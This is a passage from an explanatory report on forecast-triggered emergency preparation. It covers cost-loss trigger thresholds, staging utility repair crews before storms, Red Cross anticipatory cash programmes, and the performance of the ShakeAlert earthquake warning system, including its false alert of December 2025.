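A rough range of losses is often enough to apply the rule, though critics object that nobody knows the costs. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, accept that losses are hard to estimate, since they vary with the size of the hazard and who is exposed to it, and that planners may leave out harms they can't price. If the avoidable loss in the flood example could be between $5 million and $20 million, the threshold is between 7.5 and 30 per cent. The agency can act on forecasts above 30 per cent, do nothing below 7.5 per cent, and debate only those in between.

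Forecasters can help by showing how useful a forecast is at different protection costs. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast was worth using only if protection cost between 6 and 56 per cent of the loss. An ensemble was worth using from 1 to 89 per cent, so its users need to know much less about their costs. The models in *Probabilistic Transformers* added little or no value for rain and wind when protection cost less than 1 per cent of the loss. When protection is that cheap, a user may do better to stay protected all season.

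According to the UN's account, the cost of error is "embedded in the trigger" whether or not anyone writes it down. An agency that picks a 50 per cent trigger because it sounds balanced is treating a missed flood as no worse than staging supplies for nothing.

The objection about who pays is harder to answer. In the flood example, the agency spends the $1.5 million, while households and shops suffer most of the $10 million loss. If only $2 million of that loss would fall on the agency's own budget, its private threshold is 75 per cent, and it would fail to prepare for most floods. Listing who bears each cost exposes this mismatch. The person who signs the trigger has to decide whose losses to include in the formula, and in public work they should include everyone's.

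False alarms can also change the costs. Practitioners told Thompson and Gibbins that false alarms and misses reduce trust in a scheme and make it less effective. MacLeod and colleagues' formula includes a term for the extra cost of acting in vain, though they set it to zero in their calculations. If each needless staging does $500,000 of harm to the agency's standing, F becomes 2 and the threshold rises from 15 to 19 per cent. If instead people stop cooperating, so that staging prevents only $8 million of damage, the threshold also rises to about 19 per cent. The agency should therefore recalculate after each season. The effect probably matters more for public warnings than for pumps in a yard that few people notice.

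MacLeod and colleagues also point out that the rule brings a net benefit only on average. They simulated a million sequences of hazards and forecasts for each level of skill, and found that a trigger based on seasonal forecasts could plausibly take more than a decade to show its value. Weather forecasts give more chances to act, so the wait should be shorter, but runs of false alarms are still common. In the flood replay, 65 per cent of stagings were needless, so the chance that the first three would all be needless is more than one in four. An agency that abandons its trigger after three false alarms may therefore be discarding a good one. It should judge the trigger against the replay, and before the season starts it should set aside enough money for a run of needless stagings, or a few in spring could leave nothing for a flood in autumn.

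## Pre-staging crews, equipment and relief supplies

A trigger determines when to act, but the organisation still has to decide how much to send and where to hold it. An electricity company takes the weather forecast, estimates the damage, works out how many crews the repairs will need, and chooses where those crews will wait.

### From a weather forecast to a number of crews

The damage is hard to estimate because it depends on trees, soil and old poles as well as on the wind. Trees are involved in more than 90 per cent of the power cuts during Connecticut storms, according to Eversource Energy Center's *Did You Know?*. The centre is a partnership between the University of Connecticut and the utility Eversource, and its Outage Prediction Model estimates how many faults a storm will cause in the local network. According to the centre's *Predicting Outages*, Eversource uses these estimates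 to pre-stage crews, with the first estimates available up to three days ahead and updated every six hours.

Cerrai (2026), in *Power Outage Prediction and Grid Resilience*, gives the model's median error for four utilities.

| Type of storm | Eversource | Avangrid | Dominion | Exelon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 38% | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| Thunderstorms | 38% | 33% | 32% | 19% |
| Winter storms | 67% | 42% | 62% | 48% |
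| Extreme storms | 33% | 30% | 17% | 19% |

A median error of 38 per cent is large. If a storm causes 500 faults, the forecast has an even chance of being wrong by more than 190. But Cerrai, who directs the centre, says the error was above 300 per cent ten years ago.

These errors come from past storms, and errors in a live weather forecast can add to them. *From Forecast to Action* (2025) tested a model of power cuts during tropical cyclones on the Chinese coast. With real weather forecasts 24 hours ahead, the model overestimated the area that would lose power but still identified the worst-hit districts. The paper calls this a conservative bias that ensures adequate preparation, which is generous, because crews sent to undamaged districts are unavailable where repairs are needed.

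Forecasts for single neighbourhoods are weaker still. In a test on Detroit storms, *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) found a correlation of 0.349 between predicted and actual power cuts, so the predictions explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. The model was better at ranking neighbourhoods by risk than at predicting numbers. A utility can use the ranking to choose between depots, but it shouldn't assign crews to particular streets before the storm.

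A utility can calculate how many crews it needs from the number of faults it expects. Suppose a large utility expects 190 faults, and each takes a crew three hours, including the drive, for a total of 570 crew-hours. A crew working 16 hours a day for three days supplies 48 hours, so the utility needs about 12 crews. If its managers have promised to restore power within one day, it needs 36. The promised restoration time can change the number of crews more than a typical forecast error does, so managers should decide on it before the software calculates that number.

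### How many crews to stage

Twelve is only the most likely number of crews needed, and the utility may want more in case the storm is worse than expected. The right number depends on how bad it would be to send too few crews compared with sending too many.

Suppose a missing crew costs $40,000 in longer power cuts, while an idle crew costs $10,000 in wages, travel and rooms. (Both figures are invented. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, found no daily rates for storm crews that they could cite.) The utility should add one more crew as long as

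chance the crew is needed × $40,000 > chance it is idle × $10,000

The two sides are equal when the chance of need is 20 per cent, the same threshold the cost rule for triggers gives. The utility therefore stages enough crews to cover the need in 80 per cent of cases (the 80th percentile of predicted need), because 40,000 / (40,000 + 10,000) = 0.8.

| Crews needed | Chance of needing exactly this many | Chance that this many is enough | Average cost of staging this many |
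|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | $224,000 |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | $154,000 |
| 12 | 25% | 55% | $104,000 |
| 14 | 15% | 70% | $79,000 |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | $69,000 |
| 20 | 10% | 95% | $79,000 |
| 26 | 5% | 100% | $124,000 |

Sixteen crews is the cheapest choice. It is the smallest number in the table that is enough at least 80 per cent of the time. Staging twelve crews, the most likely need, would leave fewer idle but cost $35,000 more on average.

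The rule relies on the forecast's range as well as its middle value, and the range is often too narrow. Golkar and colleagues built ranges for the severity of power cuts that should have contained 90 per cent of events, but for tropical cyclones they contained only 48 per cent. The researchers had set the width of the ranges using data from 2023 and tested them on 2024, when hurricanes did far more damage on the American mainland. A utility that stages crews to the 80th percentile of such a range will run short far more often than one storm in five.

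### Where the crews should wait

Planners usually choose sites by imagining many versions of the storm. They pick one placement that does well on average across all of them, then reassign the crews once they know the real damage. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) writes this as a single sum to minimise. In simplified form, it is

total cost = Σ C(l) × x(l) + Σ p(s) × H(s, x)

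The symbol Σ means "add up". In the first part, x(l) is the number of crews at site l, and C(l) is the cost of placing each crew there. In the second, p(s) is the probability of storm version s, and H(s, x) is the harm from power cuts in that version if the crews start from those sites and follow the best repair schedule. The paper measures harm by putting a price on each hour a house has no power, and the price rises after a deadline linked to how fast buildings cool.

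Suppose a utility can station its crews in the north, in the south or at a depot halfway between, all at the same cost. A storm has a 60 per cent chance of hitting the north and a 40 per cent chance of hitting the south.

| Crews wait in | Harm if the north is hit | Harm if the south is hit | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north | $100,000 | $400,000 | $220,000 |
| The south | $400,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 |
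| The middle | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

The middle depot has the lowest average, though it isn't the best site in either case. A planner who prepared only for the most likely storm would have put everyone in the north.

After the storm, crews and equipment are already in place and the damage is known, so the software only has to plan the repairs. *Multi-agent Power Grid Restoration Under Uncertainty Considering Coupled Transportation-Power Networks* (2025) plans them on a map of actual roads and matches specialised crews to the type and severity of each fault.

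The method assumes that crews can move. A utility's own crews usually can, but Golkar and colleagues assume that crews from distant utilities cannot be redirected once they set off, because each staging site needs lodging, fuel and equipment arranged in advance. A bad first choice is therefore much harder to correct for these crews. It makes sense to let software move local crews within limits, while a person approves any request for crews from several states away.

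### When to ask for outside crews

In a large storm, American utilities borrow crews from one another under mutual aid agreements. Borrowing crews can cost a big utility tens of millions of dollars a day. The agreements fix the rates beforehand, so a utility that asks late pays no more per crew, but it may get fewer crews because other utilities are asking too. Asking early brings more crews but means relying on a less accurate forecast.

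Golkar and colleagues measured both effects for 2,491 American counties. They ranked the counties by risk using forecasts from two AI weather models, assumed crews were staged in the top tenth, and calculated how much of the actual disruption occurred there. The table shows the results for the worst periods of 2024.

| Request made | All crews arrive | 80% arrive | 60% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | 35.6% | 30.8% | 25.8% |
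| 2 days before | 32.7% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| 3 days before | 31.6% | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| 5 days before | 23.8% | 19.8% | 15.8% |

Choosing counties by their past record alone would have covered about 19 per cent of the disruption, and perfect foresight about 89 per cent. The five-day forecast is only a little better than the past record. For Hurricane Helene, the counties chosen three days ahead accounted for 47.5 per cent of the disruption, but those chosen five days ahead accounted for only 18.7 per cent.

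Asking for crews three days before the storm gives the same result as asking one day before and receiving 83 per cent of the crews requested. A utility that wants 40 crews does better to wait if it expects to get 36 one day before, and to ask early if it expects only 28. This break-even figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 63 to 100 per cent, because the worst periods of 2024 fell in only 18 separate weeks. The calculation also assumes that a utility short of crews gives up its least important sites first, and waiting would look worse if the shortage fell at random.

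Other results support waiting. Crews can do little in advance about a power cut that has already begun, so the researchers also counted only counties where power cuts had started within the past day. The share covered on that measure rose from 43.1 per cent three days ahead to 50.6 per cent one day ahead, a clearer gain than in the main test.

The storm company's written limits cover only the last 36 hours before the wind arrives, so its software could not make the request three days ahead. That is probably right, because the request is expensive and depends on what neighbouring utilities will do, which a manager may know from a phone call.

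Better forecasts don't always lead to better placement. When Golkar and colleagues added data on soil, snow and tree cover, the model's skill at predicting power cuts a day ahead rose by 17.5 per cent, but the share of disruption covered did not measurably change. Much of the added data described where trees grow, which hardly changes between storms. A buyer should ask a vendor how many crews the new model would have placed better.

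The buyer should also ask when each piece of test data became available. Rainfall over the three days before a storm helps prediction, but those three days must end when the forecast is issued. If they end when the storm arrives, the data include some information about the storm the model is supposed to predict. In the study, correcting this error cut the apparent skill of the soil and tree data by 42 to 53 per cent.

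### Too many crews, and too few

Florida Power & Light had about 17,000 workers ready for Hurricane Dorian in 2019, but the storm stayed offshore. The company spent more than $200 million, and fewer than 200,000 customers lost power. The staging may still have been a sound decision, because Dorian had just devastated the northern Bahamas and a small change in its path would have brought it to Florida.

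In August 2020, Eversource made the opposite mistake in Connecticut. It had to file its damage estimate with regulators before it could bring in outside crews. It filed on a Friday, four days before Tropical Storm Isaias arrived, because it otherwise "risked losing these crews to another utility", a spokesman told Connecticut Public (2020). The university sent its outage forecast a day later, when the storm was still south of Florida. Isaias then cut power to more than 600,000 Eversource customers, far more than the company had prepared for, and some waited over a week for repairs. Regulators later fined the company more than $28 million.

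Waiting for the model might not have helped Eversource. Connecticut Public Radio's *Creating A More Perfect Storm Outage Prediction System* reports that an earlier version had failed to predict the severity of a late-October storm in the state. The company might have done better to request crews early and revise the request with each new forecast. Software can do this reliably if the agreement lets a utility add or release crews.

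### Fire engines in California

California pays local fire departments to staff extra engines and move them towards places where forecasters expect dangerous fire weather. Local chiefs request the money and the state's Office of Emergency Services approves it, so people make both decisions. The 2019 state budget set aside $25 million a year for this.

Before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the state had placed dozens of engines in southern California. The city's own fire department had more than forty spare engines but staffed only five, and it sent no extra engines to Pacific Palisades before the fire there started. That fire killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,000 buildings. Former chiefs said that engines waiting nearby could have attacked the fire sooner. The department's leaders replied that they also had to cover the rest of the city and that the wind was too strong for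 a few more engines to matter.

Neither side can prove its case, and nobody appears to have published a fair comparison of fires with and without engines already in place. Such a comparison would be difficult because the state sends engines where the danger is greatest. The fires there are likely to be worse than average, so the programme could look useless even if it worked well.

### How relief agencies prepare

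Aid agencies call this practice anticipatory action. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs a disaster fund that pays for it through Early Action Protocols. Prepare Center's planning guide, *Section 5*, describes each protocol as a plan, made before a hazard appears, that names the actions, the people who will carry them out and the resources.

When a forecast reaches the plan's trigger, the fund releases money it has already promised, without a new appeal to donors. A plan that starts several days ahead also needs a rule for stopping if the forecast weakens. The team might check the latest forecast before loading the trucks and again before sending any cash. Once it has sent the cash, it can still recall the trucks but can't get the money back.

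The fund pays for three kinds of work, two of which cost money even if no disaster comes. Readiness means training volunteers and watching forecasts each year. Pre-positioning means buying and storing supplies before there is any forecast. Early action is what the agency does after the trigger, including pre-staging. Suppose a two-year plan costs 220,000 Swiss francs, with 30,000 for readiness, 45,000 for stock and 145,000 for early action. If the trigger is never reached, the agency keeps the 145,000 but has spent the other 75,000. Some of the stock may still be useful later.

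This makes a rarely activated plan expensive. If each useful activation of the example plan is worth 150,000 francs more than the early action costs, the plan needs one about every four years to pay for itself. Donors want to know this break-even rate for real programmes, but Humphrey and Kurtz, in *Beyond ‘Does it work?’*, say the system-wide cost studies needed to calculate it are still missing. They put anticipatory action at around 1 per cent of humanitarian spending.

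### What happened when the triggers were reached

The IFRC introduced a simplified protocol in 2022, with a budget limit of 220,000 Swiss francs. By June 2025 it had approved 21 such protocols, and five had been activated, according to its *Pilot phase Review* (2025).

| Activation | Did the hazard come? |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, cold wave | Yes |
| Nigeria, floods | Yes |
| Greece, heatwave | Yes |
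| Nepal, floods | No |
| Djibouti, floods | No |

Only one of the five activations was both correct and on time. Two were false, and two came before a real hazard but much later than planned, which left less time to protect people. The false activation rate was 40 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The activations reached at least 176,736 people, about 108,000 of whom received only a warning on social media. The review did not measure whether the help made people better off.

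Funding sometimes arrived after the trigger. In Djibouti, the fund's money arrived seven days after the official notification, so the national society started with its own money. It spent a week helping people prepare for a flood that never came. In Greece, the IFRC approved the activation the same day, and work began two days later. The heatwave lasted about ten days, twice as long as the planned activities, so the Greek Red Cross had to extend them.

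A plan can also miss a disaster. In September 2025, severe floods hit Pakistan without setting off the simplified plan. Its trigger depended on the Kabul River, while much of the worst damage in the region came from cloudbursts outside the area it covered. The Pakistan Red Crescent had a larger plan nearly ready, and rivers reached two of its triggers on 29 and 31 August, but the IFRC had not yet given final approval, so the fund couldn't pay. The German Red Cross and the German government paid instead.

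These problems may help explain why activations have not increased. In its annual report on the fund, IFRC (2026) counted eight activations in 2025 across all types of protocol, the same as in each of the previous three years. It had approved many more plans and expected activations to rise, and it is studying why they did not. The fund's spending on anticipatory action still grew, from 9.4 million francs in 2024 to 12.7 million in 2025. New rules let a national society activate a plan twice before revising it, as Mozambique did for floods in February and December.

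### Trials of early cash

The best evidence on acting early comes from trials that gave some households cash before a disaster and compared them with others. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) brings together the main results.

| Country and hazard | Early transfer | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, flood | $115 | Same amount after the flood | Better food security and wellbeing at first, then no difference |
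| Bangladesh, flood | $41 | Same amount after the flood | The same, with less costly borrowing at first |
| Nigeria, severe flood | $400 | Cash after the flood | No clear difference in food or spending, but more steps to protect homes and belongings |
| Mongolia, extreme winter | $236 | Herders without the early cash | Little change in consumption, but poorer herders avoided large livestock losses |
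| Somalia, drought | $210 at once | $70 a month for three months | Both helped with food, but only the single payment clearly reduced livestock losses |
| Niger, drought | Cash before the drought | Usual aid after it | Better food security, but no difference in livelihoods |

The synthesis also describes the Nepal and Bangladesh transfers as typically $40 to $60, which doesn't match the $115 it gives for Nepal. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with later cash.

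In Nepal and Bangladesh, families who received cash early ate better during the flood, which matters, but those who received it afterwards soon caught up. If help after a flood works almost as well, a missed trigger does less harm than planners may assume. A false alarm also wastes less money than it does for a utility, because a poor family can still use the cash. An agency that sets its trigger with the cost rule should lower its figures for both the harm from a missed trigger and the cost of a false alarm.

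In Nigeria and Mongolia, early cash let people do things that would have been impossible later. The Nigerian families strengthened their shelters, protected their belongings and prepared to leave. A herder can use early cash to buy fodder before a hard winter, but money that arrives in spring is too late to save animals that have already died. Neither study followed the families long enough to show whether their incomes stayed higher.

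Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people have a clear step they can take in time. That is plausible, but the first two conditions are hard to separate. Nigeria had both the largest payment and one of the most severe threats, so its result can't show which mattered. The Somali trial is more informative because similar households received the same total in different ways. Its results support paying enough at once to cover the protective step, such as buying a truckload of fodder.

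The Niger result shows a limit of triggers, which work best when there is something useful to do between the warning and the event. Drought developed slowly there, alongside insecurity and crop pests, and families had no obvious moment when spending the money would save their livelihoods.

A broader evaluation was more favourable. Gaus, Steets and Kröner (2026), in *Evaluation of GFFO funding on Anticipatory Action*, studied projects funded by the German foreign office, with visits to Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. They found benefits even when help came late or the hazard struck outside the forecast location. Nearly 70 per cent of their 38 survey respondents called the approach much more effective than traditional aid. All 38 had received German money for this work, so the survey is weak evidence and the field visits deserve more weight.

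### Whether an automatic trigger beats a person

None of these trials shows that an automatic trigger makes better decisions than people do. They compared early cash with later cash, different payments or no early cash. A committee that read the same forecast and paid on the same day would presumably have produced the same results. The tests of crew placement do not show it either, because they compare forecasts with one another and not with an experienced storm manager's judgment.

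There is almost no direct evidence on this question. The Red Cross cases describe delays, but they have no comparison group and their results are mixed. In Pakistan, a missing signature would have stopped help if people had not found other money. In Greece, human approval took less than a day. The fund also has a quicker route for imminent disasters, in which staff review a request and transfer the money within 24 hours. The Jamaica Red Cross used it before Hurricane Melissa in 2025. If staff can reliably meet that 24-hour limit, automatic release saves at most a day, which matters for a flash flood but hardly at all for a drought.

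Pre-agreed rules also prevent an argument about whether to spend the money each time a forecast worsens, a benefit the trials don't measure. But users don't seem to want the rules to be absolute. IFRC recommends clearer guidance on whether a national society may activate a plan when its formal trigger has not been met, and on who has the authority to decide.

Any organisation could gather better evidence with little extra work. Before each storm, the duty manager would write down how many crews she would call and when, without seeing the software's recommendation. After two or three seasons, the company could count hits, misses and false alarms for both the manager and the software. A relief fund could go further and randomly assign districts to automatic release or release by committee, with the same forecast and budget for all.

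### When several triggers claim the same resource

One large storm can set off many utilities' triggers at once. As an earlier example showed, three utilities with modest limits can together request more contract crews than exist. If crews go to whoever asks first, each utility has a reason to lower its trigger and ask before the others. This race, which faster software would only speed up, makes everyone's placement worse because crews committed five days ahead go to poorly chosen places.

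A shared coordinator can prevent this. The Edison Electric Institute, an association of American electricity companies, coordinates a voluntary network that helps divide mutual aid crews among its members. Such a coordinator could extend the stocking rule by giving each crew to the utility most likely to need one more. If one crew is left, and the chance of needing it is 70 per cent at one utility and 30 per cent at another, the first should get it. The coordinator should also account for the harm an outage would cause, since restoring power to a hospital matters more than restoring it to holiday homes. It also has to check the forecasts, because a utility that exaggerates its risk would get more crews.

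Each utility's software should also treat a request as unfilled until the pool confirms it, and recalculate placements if the utility receives only eight of the twelve crews it requested. Each reservation should expire unless the utility renews it after the next forecast, so that crews return to the pool when a storm changes course. The pool also needs a single register of commitments, because otherwise two programs may assign the same generator.

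Relief agencies can share one set of activation criteria. In Fiji, the Red Cross, several UN agencies and the government's disaster office do this, which reduces duplication. In Nepal, the Red Cross has its own flood plan in the west and also supplies volunteers for a UN plan in the east. If both regions flooded in the same week, both plans could need the same Red Cross staff. Gaus and colleagues found that agencies' local plans were often poorly coordinated, and recommend that Germany require more coordination from the partners it funds.

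Money can run out in the same way. *Financing the Forecast-Based Early Action Protocols* examines the risk that the Red Cross fund will be exhausted, and how much the estimate depends on the assumed correlation between triggers. Suppose a fund supports ten plans, each with a one in five chance of being triggered in a given year, and holds enough money for four. The chance of a shortage is about 3 per cent if the plans are independent, but 20 per cent if one climate pattern triggers all ten together. A fund that covers a single region should therefore hold more money or agree in advance on who gets paid first.

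## Sending earthquake alerts and stopping trains automatically

A utility has hours or days before a storm for someone to approve a call-up, but an earthquake leaves only seconds. ShakeAlert, the West Coast warning system described earlier, therefore detects ground motion and publishes its message without human approval. USGS opened it to the public in October 2019, so its record is now long enough to show how often its alerts are right.

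### From the first ground motion to a phone

Earthquakes send out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and seldom do damage. USGS explains that S-waves follow at about 4 kilometres a second and carry most of the dangerous shaking. Data travel much faster than either, so alerts from sensors near the fault can reach people farther away before the S-waves do.

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues) describes how the current software, which went live in March 2024, turns ground motion into a message.

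1. P-waves reach the nearest sensors. A program called EPIC waits for at least four stations to report them, then estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude.
2. A second program, FinDer, uses the strength of the shaking to estimate how far the fault has broken and in which direction. A third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, but it contributes only when it puts the magnitude at 7 or more.
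3. Other software combines these estimates and predicts the shaking at each distance.
4. A decision module publishes a message if the magnitude and the shaking are above set minimums. For a shallow earthquake among closely spaced stations, this happens about 4 to 6 seconds after the fault starts to slip.
5. Phone companies, apps and other licensed partners deliver the alert. Many people receive it 0.5 to 5 seconds after publication. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones through FEMA's system, took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds in a 2019 test.

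People then need another 5 to 15 seconds to take cover and hold on. The next table shows what would happen if somebody had to approve the message first. It assumes ShakeAlert publishes after 5 seconds and delivery takes 3.

| Distance from the epicentre | S-waves arrive after | Warning with no approval | Warning if approval takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5 seconds | None (3 seconds late) | None (13 seconds late) |
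| 40 km | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | None (8 seconds late) |
| 60 km | 15 seconds | 7 seconds | None (3 seconds late) |
| 100 km | 25 seconds | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

Ten seconds is an optimistic estimate for approval, since the reviewer would have to be at the screen already and would see only a few seconds of data from a handful of sensors. Waiting for approval would remove the warning for the places likely to shake hardest. Even without that delay, people within about 30 kilometres of the epicentre get no warning in this example.

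### Thresholds for phones and machines

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake, while the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale (MMI) describes its effects at one place. At MMI 3, "weak", the shaking may feel like a passing truck. ShakeAlert is mainly meant to warn people before shaking reaches MMI 6, "strong", when damage becomes likely.

The phone thresholds below come mainly from ShakeAlert's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026). USGS published the minimum threshold for machines in June 2021.

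| Channel | Lowest estimated magnitude | Lowest predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | MMI 4, light |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | MMI 4, light |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3, weak |
| Android, quiet notification | 4.5 | MMI 3, weak |
| Android, loud alert | 4.5 | MMI 5, moderate |
| Machines | 4.0 | The operator chooses, within USGS limits |

McGuire and colleagues report that licensed operators, including the phone services, set their triggers at predicted intensities from 2.5 to 5.5. A railway can use a low trigger if the action it triggers automatically meets the pilot conditions described earlier.

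Two people in the same room may get different warnings. If ShakeAlert estimates a magnitude of 4.7 and weak shaking, an Android phone shows a notification, but an iPhone shows one only if its owner has installed MyShake.

The low thresholds also cause many people to receive alerts for earthquakes they don't feel. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude-5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County caused damage and injuries near its source. Well over a million people received alerts, including some in Oakland and Concord, where most people felt no shaking. A USGS scientist quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) said that the low setting gives people near the epicentre more time but also sends alerts to others much farther away.

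### Early alerts and accurate ones

Waiting to see how large an earthquake becomes uses up most of the warning time, because the fault may keep breaking for tens of seconds. In 2018 Sarah Minson of USGS and her colleagues calculated the warning times that a system with no processing or delivery delays could give. They found that people willing to act on a prediction of light shaking would get longer and more dependable warnings than people who wanted alerts only for strong shaking.

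Local variation in shaking is another reason to set the threshold low. ShakeAlert predicts the median shaking for an area, so about half the places in it will shake harder than predicted. If a school district wants to warn every school that will reach MMI 5 but sends alerts only where the prediction is at least 5, it will miss schools where the prediction was 4 and the soil amplified the shaking, even if ShakeAlert got the magnitude and location right. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested alert thresholds using shaking maps from 143 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. They recommend a threshold below the level the user cares about, low enough to catch most of the places that need a warning but not so low that most of the extra alerts go to people who feel nothing. The thresholds that struck this balance also gave the longest warnings.

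McGuire and colleagues reached a compatible result by replaying recorded earthquakes from the West Coast and Japan through version 3. Warning times dropped sharply when the trigger rose from MMI 4 to MMI 5. The magnitude threshold mattered less, and they think operators could raise it to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes. Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5.5 would exclude roughly nine in ten of the earthquakes that now qualify.

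That would greatly reduce needless alerts, but it would leave little margin for underestimating an earthquake's magnitude. ShakeAlert's first estimate for a magnitude-7.0 earthquake in 2024 was only 5.6, and the Mendocino County earthquake that injured people in 2026 was also a 5.6. A slightly lower first estimate in either case would have delayed or prevented the alert. McGuire and colleagues expect too many needless alerts to make people stop responding, but say that researchers don't yet understand this effect well for earthquake warnings.

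Version 3 also waits until five seconds after the first message before alerting places more than 100 kilometres from the earthquake, because its faster method of estimating magnitude tends to start too high. After this "Alert Pause", the alert goes to the whole area that the latest estimate covers. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 within five seconds, and the pause prevented needless wireless alerts in Sacramento. People close to the epicentre are still alerted using the exaggerated first estimate, because a five-second delay would leave them too little warning.

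### Hits, misses and what to count

ShakeAlert's record for October 2019 to September 2023 looks very different depending on the starting point. The figures below come from *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) and *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

| Starting point | Total | Result |
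|---|---|---|
| Real earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in the alerting area | 53 | 41 alerts, 12 misses |
| Events that ShakeAlert itself put at 4.5 or more | 95 | 94 real earthquakes |
| Earthquakes of 5.0 or more that called for a wireless alert | 11 | 8 sent without delay, 3 not sent |

The miss rate in the first row is 22.6 per cent, more than twice the USGS limit of 10 per cent. ShakeAlert located seven of the twelve missed earthquakes in the wrong place and underestimated the other five. Some of them were offshore or at the edge of the sensor network, where the system has little data.

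The second row makes the system look almost perfect because it leaves out earthquakes that ShakeAlert did not detect. It also includes smaller earthquakes that the system overestimated. Lux and her colleagues report that seven of the 95 events were "false" under ShakeAlert's own rule because no catalogued earthquake matched them within 100 kilometres and 30 seconds. Six of the seven were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. Residents who felt the shaking would be unlikely to call those alerts false, but a railway might if the error made it stop trains on the wrong side of a mountain range.

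ShakeAlert correctly detected the earthquakes in the third row, but software faults or problems with the connection to FEMA stopped three of the alerts. Those count as misses for anyone relying on a single channel. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using "Did You Feel It?"*, Saunders and Wald (2025) studied survey answers after six California earthquakes. They found more late and missing alerts than the publication times would imply, which suggests further losses on the way to people's phones.

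By December 2025 the MyShake team had counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. The increase from 41 is probably due to two more years of earthquakes and a broader way of counting, closer to the one that gave 95 events.

Warning times in damaging earthquakes matter more than these totals. In the magnitude-7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, no site that recorded MMI 7 or more could have had a usable warning, even with instant delivery. In the magnitude-6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, places that reached MMI 8 had 0 to 12 seconds of warning.

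The largest test so far came on 5 December 2024, when a magnitude-7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino. The first estimate took 15 seconds because there were few sensors near the source. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones in California and Oregon received about five million alerts, and that the longest possible warnings before MMI 6 shaking were between 5 and 55 seconds. The estimated location stayed accurate partly by luck, because one station had triggered early on a spurious signal. The paper lists the handling of such triggers among the system's weaknesses, and they caused a much worse failure a year after the earthquake.

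### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude-5.9 earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno within 12, according to its event summary (ShakeAlert, 2025). Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and the phone operating systems all passed on the warning, and people as far away as San Francisco received instructions on their phones to drop, cover and hold on.

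Five stations near the state border had supplied the data. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the errors to three separate problems.

| Stations | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Three | Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres produced false readings |
| One | The seismometer malfunctioned |
| One | Local noise in a town set it off, which is common but rarely produces so strong a signal |

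The minimum of four stations is meant to prevent this, but it works well only if stations fail independently. Suppose each station has one chance in 1,000 of giving a false reading in a given minute. The chance that four particular stations all do so in the same minute is one in a trillion. But if three of them share a data link that also fails one time in 1,000, a link failure and a false reading from the fourth station are enough, and the chance rises to one in a million. The overall chance is higher still, because many other stations could supply the fourth reading. The earlier warning about checkers that share data with the system they check applies here too.

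ShakeAlert's software has other safeguards against bad signals. USGS said these had "proved insufficient" but did not explain which check let the readings through. The head of Nevada's seismological laboratory said that a faulty power system at one station had played a part. Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that a Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert said this station had disrupted the data transmission and the software should have discarded the bad data. One faulty power system may therefore have corrupted the readings of all three stations.

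The Alert Pause couldn't catch the error either, because it catches first estimates that soon fall, and this one stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last. A person taking a quick look might also have missed the error. A real magnitude-5.7 earthquake had struck about 40 kilometres farther east almost exactly a year before, so another one nearby would have seemed plausible.

USGS soon cancelled the alert, removed the event from its website and posted a statement that no earthquake had happened. By then at least one television station had reported the earthquake. MyShake's team at Berkeley posted its explanation at 9:55, nearly two hours after the alert. The leader of ShakeAlert's operations team said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* that it was the first alert the system had delivered when there was no earthquake. One false alert among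 more than 170 real ones is far below the USGS plan's limit of one in ten.

California's governor linked the false alert to federal staff cuts, and the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical. The published findings support the department on the immediate cause, but they don't show whether more staff would have found the faulty equipment sooner. Five members of Congress from California wrote to the director of USGS to ask whether the agency would add further checks before public alerts (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

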